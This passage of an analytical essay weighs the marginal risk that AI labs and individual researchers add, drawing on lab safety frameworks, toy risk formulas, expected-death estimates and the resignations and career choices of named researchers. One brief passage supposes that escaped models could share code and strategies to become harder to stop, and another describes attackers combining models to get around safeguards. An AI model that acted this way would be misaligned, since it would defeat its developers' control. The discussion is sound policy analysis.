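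Comparisons with competitors can also make Anthropic more cautious. If every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to delay its models until it matches them. If Anthropic clearly leads, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes its lead is significant. The second promise may rarely apply, since Epoch put the typical lead at about seven weeks.

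Critics see Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy as a retreat. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that Anthropic restore its commitments to pause. A defender of the change, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

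OpenAI's clause may not last either. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting it by August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its own standards, so a company that reserves the right to relax its safeguards does not necessarily use it.

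Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to consider rivals' weakly protected models when it decides whether a model that could be misused is safe enough to release. It makes no such allowance for loss-of-control risks from automated AI research or from models pursuing unintended goals. For both misuse and loss of control, however, Google may accept weaker protection against theft if that protection matches what others apply to similar models.

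The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the EU AI Act, is less clear. Williams and colleagues read it as permitting comparisons with openly available models when a company decides how to protect a model from theft, but they could not tell whether it permits them for other safety measures.

### When each lab can cause its own accident

Suppose that each of n labs has a probability p of causing a catastrophic accident in a given month, independently of the others. All of them get through the month safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. One more lab with the same p therefore adds:

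**added risk = p × (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each lab independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given month, adding a fifth lab raises the total risk from 3.94 to 4.90 percent. That is 0.96 percentage points, almost the full 1 point the lab would add if it were the only one. The increase is slightly smaller because the fifth lab's accident makes no difference if another lab also causes a catastrophe that month.

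The discount grows over longer periods. A lab with a monthly risk of 1 percent has an 11.4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If four other labs run the same risk, there is a 38 percent chance that at least one of them will cause a catastrophe that year, so the fifth lab adds 7 points. A new lab adds much less than its own risk only if the risk without it is already very high.

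Assuming that labs' risks are independent may overstate what a new lab adds, because labs use similar methods. Suppose half of each lab's 1 percent risk comes from causes that would affect every lab at once. The fifth lab then adds about 0.49 percentage points. If nine-tenths of the risk is shared, it adds 0.10.

Labs that use the same training methods can still have separate accidents. Suppose nobody knows whether current methods are safe, and there is an even chance that they carry no risk or that they give each lab a 2 percent risk of an accident every month. Each lab's risk then averages 1 percent a month. A fifth lab adds 0.92 percentage points to the monthly chance of at least one accident, because if the methods are dangerous, each lab has its own separate chance of an accident. The fifth lab would add nothing only if a flaw that caused a disaster at one lab were certain to cause one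 at the others too.

The formula could also understate the danger from several careless labs. Williams and colleagues suggest that if several models escaped their developers' control, they might exchange code and strategies and become harder to stop. They also note that ordinary accidental harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people who use unsafe models.

### When an attacker picks the weakest model

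Misuse can work differently, because an attacker needs only one model. If attackers know every model and always use the one that helps them most, one more model adds:

**added risk = chance of an attempt × improvement over the best model already available to the attacker**

A new model does not improve attackers' abilities if it helps them no more than an existing one. How much a model helps depends on its capability and safeguards, so a highly capable model with strong safeguards may be less useful to an attacker than an older one with weak safeguards.

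In an invented example, there is a 10 percent chance each year that a group attempts a catastrophic attack, and the best existing model gives the group a 5 percent chance of success. The yearly risk is 0.5 percent. A new model that is just as useful to the group adds no risk, while one that raises the chance of success to 6 percent adds 0.1 percentage points.

Williams and colleagues list conditions that have to hold for a company to match a rival's weak safeguards without raising misuse risk. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

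The table shows what happens in the same example when different assumptions fail.

| Situation | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model is as useful to attackers as the best existing one | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0 |
| New model is slightly more useful | 0.50% | 0.60% | 0.10 |
| A company matches a rival's weak safeguards, and a fifth of attackers would only ever use the company's model | 0.42% | 0.50% | 0.08 |
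| Four models exist, and a fifth gives attackers one more independent 5% chance | 1.85% | 2.26% | 0.41 |
| New model is strong where the existing one is weak | 0.50% | 2.50% | 2.00 |

In the third row, the company gave up safeguards that had cut the chance of success with its model to 1 percent. This adds a fifth as much risk as it would if every attacker used that company's model.

The fourth row is closer to the accident formula. Models with equally strong safeguards may have different weaknesses, so an attacker who fails to get around one model's safeguards can try the next model. Another model with equally strong safeguards adds no risk only if an attacker who fails with one model would fail with them all.

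The last row assumes that an attack has two stages. The existing model gives attackers a 50 percent chance of succeeding at the first stage and 10 percent at the second, while the new model gives them 10 percent at the first and 50 percent at the second. An attacker who uses either model alone has a 5 percent chance of completing the attack, but one who uses each model for the stage where it is stronger has a 25 percent chance. A company that tested the new model by itself would find it no more dangerous than the existing one.

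### Krueger's objection

In 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger criticized the use of marginal risk in AI policy. He imagines a virus laboratory so poorly secured that it has a 1 percent chance of causing a pandemic each month. Its staff then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger thinks this obviously does not make their own conduct acceptable.

The accident formula supports him. Even when there is one other careless laboratory, the first still adds 0.99 percentage points of risk a month, so its staff cannot call their marginal risk small. The example is therefore a good reply to a lab that excuses its own chance of losing control of a system by pointing to other labs, but a weaker one to a lab whose model gives attackers nothing they can't already get elsewhere.

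Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity sometimes reason that another laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several already do, while a new pathogen brings new dangers. But those laboratories work under strict government oversight, which most AI companies do not.

Apart from the arithmetic, Krueger argues that people don't usually accept "everyone else is doing it" as an excuse for endangering others, and that labs should be cooperating to avoid building unacceptably dangerous systems. He also doubts that one developer's share of the risk is small enough to be acceptable. With three to ten frontier developers, that share might naively be a third to a tenth of the total, and a tenth of an unacceptable chance of human extinction may still be unacceptable. He concedes that this overstates the share when the risks overlap or are correlated.

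The reply is that people measure the effect of almost anything by comparing it with a baseline. A lab that wants to know whether its safeguard will save lives has to ask what would happen without it, and money spent on a useless safeguard can't pay for a useful one. Krueger accepts that thinking about the margin is sometimes appropriate, but he objects to making it the standard for which risks companies may take.

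Each position seems right about a different decision. The comparison helps one lab predict the effect of acting alone, but a regulator who lets every company use its rivals as the baseline sets no limit on the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

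### Small steps from a rising baseline

Total risk can grow quickly when every lab measures its model against the latest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models of 2023 create a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. Five labs then take turns releasing models, four each per year, and each release raises the existing risk by a tenth. After two years and 40 releases, the yearly chance would be about 4.5 percent.

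| Releases since 2023 | Yearly risk | Added by the latest release (points) | Added since 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.21% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.67% | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 4.53% | 0.41 | 4.43 |

A rule that forbade any release from adding more than half a point would allow all 40. A rule that forbade more than doubling the 2023 risk would stop the eighth. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the first approach a marginal assessment and the second a static historical standard. Anthropic uses a historical baseline in one assessment, where it decides whether a model can replace rare experts in developing new biological weapons by comparing it with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

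Krueger points out that a lab can make its marginal risk look smaller by releasing more often in smaller steps, without slowing down. Splitting each release in the example into two would roughly halve the figure in the third column but leave the total unchanged.

A lab that judges its releases one at a time also underestimates its own contribution. No single release adds more than 0.41 percentage points to the yearly risk, but after two years its eight releases together add 2.4 points, because each one also raises the level that its rivals' later releases increase by a tenth. If the lab had released nothing and the other labs had still raised the risk by a tenth each time, the yearly risk would be 2.1 percent instead of 4.5. The lab's releases add less than this if its rivals would have sped up without them.

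Safeguards can decline in the same way. If two labs both kept OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival, they should not be able to keep undercutting each other. But safeguards can still fall if the labs misjudge each other. Suppose each lab underestimates the other's protection by 10 percent and sets its own 1 percent above that estimate. After each has adjusted five times in turn, protection is down to about 39 percent of its starting level, although both labs believe they have kept the promise. Williams and colleagues warn that one careless company could also set off a sudden decline if the others lowered their safeguards to keep up.

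A fixed baseline avoids both problems only if enough labs accept it. In the example, if only one lab kept to the 2023 limit, it would stop releasing more dangerous models at the eighth step while the other four continued. Anthropic cites this kind of situation as its reason for no longer making such promises alone. The same situation is a reason to make the fixed baseline a common rule.

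## Estimates for one lab and one researcher under each structure

A company that compares its model with a rival's is estimating how much risk one more release adds. A lab or researcher can make a similar estimate for working faster. The simplest way is to calculate how much risk the work would add if nothing absorbed it, then estimate how much a distant threshold, slack or rivals would reduce that amount.

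Gan's takeoff scenario suits the first step because it gives each lab's share of the hazard and a value for a month of delay. Every input below is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | The AI Futures Project's worked example, which Gan adopts |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, or 25% as a lower case | Gan's two scenarios |
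| Value of a month, if all labs arrive a month later | 0.083 of cumulative hazard, or 0.017 in the lower case | Gan calculates it from his other assumptions |
| Number of labs | Three, each carrying a third of the hazard | Gan |
| Rivals' response | None | Simplification |
| Researchers at each lab | 1,000, all equally productive | Invented |
| Effect of 0.1% more researchers | Research goes 0.05% faster, half of a proportional effect | Invented, to allow for duplicated work and limited compute |
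| Deaths in a catastrophe | 100 million | The lower end of the usual definition |

### The estimates before anything absorbs them

If one lab arrives a month later and its rivals keep their pace, the cumulative hazard falls by a third of 0.083, or about 0.028. The world has a 25 percent chance of getting through the takeoff at full speed, so:

**change in risk from one lab = 0.083 × 1/3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.7 percentage points**

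A lab that arrives a month sooner adds about the same amount.

A researcher who works on capabilities throughout the takeoff makes their lab 0.05 percent faster:

**change in arrival from one researcher = 18 months × 0.0005 = 0.009 months**

That is about six and a half hours. At 0.7 percentage points a month, it adds about 0.006 points of risk.

| Contribution | Added risk, 75% scenario (points) | Expected deaths | Added risk, 25% scenario (points) | Expected deaths |
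|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab, one month sooner | 0.69 | 690,000 | 0.43 | 430,000 |
| One lab, if 99.9% is absorbed | 0.00069 | 690 | 0.00043 | 430 |
| One researcher | 0.0062 | 6,200 | 0.0039 | 3,900 |
| One researcher, if 99.9% is absorbed | 0.0000062 | 6 | 0.0000039 | 4 |

On these assumptions, a lab that arrives a month sooner adds about 690,000 expected deaths in the 75 percent scenario, and a single researcher adds about 6,200.

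Cutting the assumed probability of catastrophe from 75 to 25 percent lowers the results by only about 40 percent. The value of a month falls by 80 percent, but the chance of getting through safely triples, so each unit of added hazard does more damage.

The length of the takeoff matters more for the researcher. When Gan lengthens it to 36 months and keeps the risk at 75 percent, the value of a month rises to 0.104, and the researcher, who works for twice as long, adds about 16,000 expected deaths. With a nine-month takeoff, the researcher adds about 1,700.

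The estimates for the researcher may also be too high, because they leave out growth in compute, which lets a lab make up lost time. If the researcher's work counts as 0.1 percent of the lab's research compute, Gan's equations give 0.0056 months instead of 0.009, and about 3,900 expected deaths in the 75 percent scenario.

The invented number of researchers is probably within a factor of a thousand of the real one. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic had about 3,000 employees of all kinds in December 2025. If a lab had 5,000 researchers, each would add a fifth as much.

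The assumption that all researchers contribute equally is less realistic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that labs find it hard to hire elite researchers and almost as hard to keep them, even with enormous pay. These researchers may each contribute far more than one part in 1,000, and others less. Many of them also move between frontier labs, which may barely change the industry's overall speed.

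### Negligible or not, structure by structure

The table below sets the limit for a negligible contribution at one expected death. This limit is a matter of judgement, and it is generous to the contributor. By Aylsworth and Pham's figures, an average American driver adds about 0.0002 expected deaths in 18 months.

A lab's effect also depends on whose systems create the danger. If every lab's systems add hazard, a month's delay at any one of the three equal labs lowers the risk by about 0.7 points. If only the most capable system matters, a month's delay by a leader more than a month ahead lowers the risk by the full 2.1 points, and a month's delay by a lab behind it has no effect unless the leader reacts.

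| Structure | Leading lab | Trailing lab | One researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, distant threshold | Negligible if the lab is nearly certain that the whole industry will stop short of it. Otherwise its work brings the crossing closer. | Negligible on the same condition. | Negligible on the same condition. A method that other people build on could still help labs cover the remaining distance. |
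| Threshold at an unknown level | Not negligible. Any advance might cross it. | Not negligible if its own systems could cause a catastrophe, or if it makes the leader hurry. Otherwise negligible. | Not negligible at a lab whose speed matters. The chance of making the difference is tiny, but the harm is enormous. |
| Graded risk | Not negligible. A month adds 0.7 to 2.1 points. | Not negligible if every lab's systems add hazard. Negligible if only the most capable system matters and the leader ignores the lab. | Not negligible at a lab whose speed matters. The work adds about 0.006 points. |
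| Slack | Not negligible. Spare capacity can cover for a few people, but not for a month of the whole lab's work. | Negligible if only the most capable system matters, because its distance behind the leader acts as slack. Otherwise not. | Negligible only if slack absorbs more than about 99.98% of the work. |
| Rivals who fill the gap | Negligible only if a rival is level with it and only the most capable system matters. | Negligible if only the most capable system matters. Not negligible if the lab could cause its own accident. | Negligible if rivals cancel the whole of the employer's effect. Otherwise not. |

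If a contributor thinks the threshold is as likely to lie in each stretch of the takeoff as Gan's hazard curve suggests, the estimates are the same for an unknown threshold as for graded risk.

A leading lab has the weakest excuse for continuing. Even if a rival is only a week behind and doesn't react, stopping delays the frontier by up to a week, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by about half a percentage point. A trailing lab has the best excuse, but it holds only if the lab's own systems can't cause a catastrophe while a slightly stronger one exists, and if the leader isn't watching it.

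### Averaging over the structures

Nobody can be sure which row of the table is right, so a contributor has to average the estimates across rows, weighting each by how likely that row is to be right. Even if slack or rivals will probably cancel out a researcher's work, its average effect can be far from zero.

Suppose a researcher is 90 percent confident that something absorbs all of their effect, and 10 percent confident that nothing absorbs any of it. Their expected contribution is a tenth of the full effect, about 620 deaths in the 75 percent scenario. A less extreme set of beliefs gives a higher figure:

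| What the researcher thinks might be true | Credence | Expected deaths if true | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The industry stops short of a distant threshold | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Slack absorbs everything | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Rivals cancel everything | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the effect survives | 20% | 3,100 | 620 |
| Nothing absorbs the effect | 10% | 6,200 | 620 |
| **Average** | | | **1,240** |

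This researcher thinks it 70 percent likely that their work makes no difference, but still adds 1,240 expected deaths.

To bring the figure below one death, the researcher would have to put the chance that nothing absorbs the work below about 1 in 6,000, and be just as sure that no large part of it gets through. A lab that arrives a month sooner would have to put that chance below about 1 in 690,000. Calling either contribution negligible therefore requires very high confidence in absorption. Evidence that a company wastes half or even nine-tenths of its extra effort is far too weak to justify that confidence.

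The 10 percent credence guarantees an expected effect of at least a tenth of the full effect only if the effect doesn't change sign under any other structure. In Gan's model, the sign changes if nobody learns anything from safety research.

If the researcher gave 10 percent to a case like that, with an effect of the same size, and 10 percent to the case where nothing absorbs the work, the two effects would cancel. But moving 5 points of credence from one case to the other would change the estimate from zero to 620 deaths, either added or prevented. A researcher in this position needs to find out whether the work adds or prevents deaths, because the effect could be large either way.

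### Displacing someone worse

The usual argument that the sign is negative, meaning the work reduces risk, is that a careful lab or employee replaces a worse one.

In Gan's 75 percent scenario, each lab contributes about 0.46 to the cumulative hazard. If a careful lab's systems are 30 percent less dangerous than those of the lab that would otherwise hold its position, the careful lab reduces the hazard by about 0.14 and lowers the risk from 75 to about 71 percent. It could reach dangerous capabilities roughly five months sooner than the careless lab and still do no net harm.

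But a careful lab may add a competitor instead of replacing one. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. He assumes that the number of labs doesn't affect the hazard at a given pace, so all of the increase comes from racing. If the third lab's own systems were perfectly safe but the other two still raced as they do in the three-lab case, the risk would be about 60 percent, which is higher than if the third lab had never entered.

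The industry's history gives some support to this objection. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto writes that OpenAI was founded to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic. This is a commentator's simplified account of several founders' motives, but if it is roughly right, the argument for displacing a worse lab helped create the race.

A careful lab can also influence its rivals. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's 2023 policy. Nobody has measured how much hazard those frameworks removed, so it is hard to compare this influence with the effect of adding a competitor.

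An individual needs a much smaller improvement than a lab does to offset the risk they add. The researcher in the example adds about 0.00025 to the cumulative hazard by speeding up the lab. Making the lab's systems 0.05 percent less dangerous would cancel that, and one careful person on a staff of a thousand might manage it.

If someone else would certainly have taken the job, the speed-up would have happened anyway and only the difference between the two people counts. The argument then works best for someone who is no better at capability research than the replacement but more careful about safety. It would be odd to be confident of that combination, since, as 80,000 Hours notes, a job offer is itself a reason to think the candidate would do the work better than the next person in line. A candidate who is 10 percent more productive still adds about 620 expected deaths through speed and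 has to make up for that with extra care.

80,000 Hours considers the replaceability argument weak for other reasons too. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, so another good candidate adds to the total work done. It also thinks that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and that by common-sense morality, people shouldn't do harmful work even if someone else would do it.

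A careful person may also become less careful on the job. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone worried about AI risk should take work that advances capabilities, and published the 11 replies in *Anonymous advice*. One respondent had found that people at these labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and social conformity. Another warned that recruits can come to dismiss the risk without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them beforehand.

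### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. His case for doing so doesn't depend on his effect being small. He thinks Anthropic is net positive for the world in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

His reasons have the same form as the displacement argument. Frontier companies are well placed to study alarming behaviour in the strongest models, set an example for the industry and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He judges that this outweighs Anthropic's marginal role in worsening the race and bringing dangerous systems closer. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic than with it.

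He points out two weaknesses himself. The comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist, and he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing good at the expense of severely damaging its business. He also warns that people can misuse the claim that others will build the technology anyway, for example to hide that they want to be involved.

Carlsmith considers whether Anthropic should shut down because it would want every lab to do so. He rejects this because some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice would not influence theirs. That is a reason not to expect rivals to follow, but a lab that shuts down can reduce risk without followers if its own systems add hazard or if it holds a lead. Carlsmith does think a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy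 or to publishing safety research.

One commenter on Carlsmith's post thought it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that he could do more good by working towards an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. The treaty suggestion matters for any such estimate because a researcher's marginal contribution depends on what they would do instead. Carlsmith says much of his own uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he doesn't give details.

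The estimate of 6,200 deaths applies poorly to him, because it is for someone who spends the whole takeoff making models more capable. He mainly tries to change how Anthropic's models behave, though a better-designed character might attract customers and so speed Anthropic up indirectly.

### Why Coxon left

Jacob Coxon's work was much closer to that of the researcher in the estimate. He spent three years working on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned publicly in September 2026. According to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026), he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He came to think that, without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown, even Anthropic could not responsibly pursue AI that outperforms people.

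Coxon's resignation post challenges the displacement argument. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes him as saying that rushing to make superintelligence safe should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He did not claim that his departure would slow Anthropic down. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that Coxon asked other lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

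In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that racing would force it to cut corners. He also described paranoia about OpenAI and China that sometimes felt excessive and can help people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, labs overestimate how bad the actors they displace would be, and displacing them does less good than their staff think.

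Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Giving up the shares makes his concern more credible but doesn't make his risk estimate more accurate.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether. This matters for the estimate because a researcher who moves to a rival takes their contribution along. But his resignation may have had more effect through publicity than through the loss of his labour. His post had more than 115 million views within days, and two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of it. In the estimate, a researcher's work over the whole takeoff moves one lab by six and a half hours. A public resignation that delayed one lab by a day would have nearly four times that effect. There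 is no evidence yet that Coxon's resignation caused such a delay.

One of the two was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, but has stayed at the company. He thinks the risk from present models is low and worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. On that view, work on today's models adds danger mainly by bringing the later systems closer.

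### Advice to engineers

While nobody knows how to build transformative AI safely, 80,000 Hours considers it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work that mainly speeds up its arrival. It allows exceptions, since some roles reduce risk more than they increase it, and an unusually responsible company that moved faster might keep less cautious ones out.

It also tentatively suggests that, among kinds of capability work, building larger models speeds up progress the most, while fine-tuning finished models and building applications contribute less. It suggests that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including those in marketing or fundraising, speed up progress to some degree.

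The anonymous respondents disagreed about how much one person matters. One thought commercial incentives drive far more capability research than the few people who follow 80,000 Hours' advice could add. This comes closest to calling the contribution negligible, but it is only about the contribution's share of the industry's total effort. Another thought the skills a junior employee gains would probably do more good than their capability work does harm, but said this might change if advancing capabilities by a month did much more harm than advancing safety research by a month does good. A third thought capability research mainly hastens the destruction of everything, and that this outweighs any benefit of having worried people inside the labs.

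By late 2026, 80,000 Hours had shifted its advice towards people who already worked at the labs. In October, its podcast host Rob Wiblin urged them to ask whether their current project was their best opportunity to delay AI that improves itself, or to stop it going wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't (80,000 Hours, *Archive*, 2026). In November, his *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* called for more staff to object loudly from inside, and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He argues that this works partly because companies fear that their staff will decide they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. Companies with that fear don't see their researchers as easy to replace.
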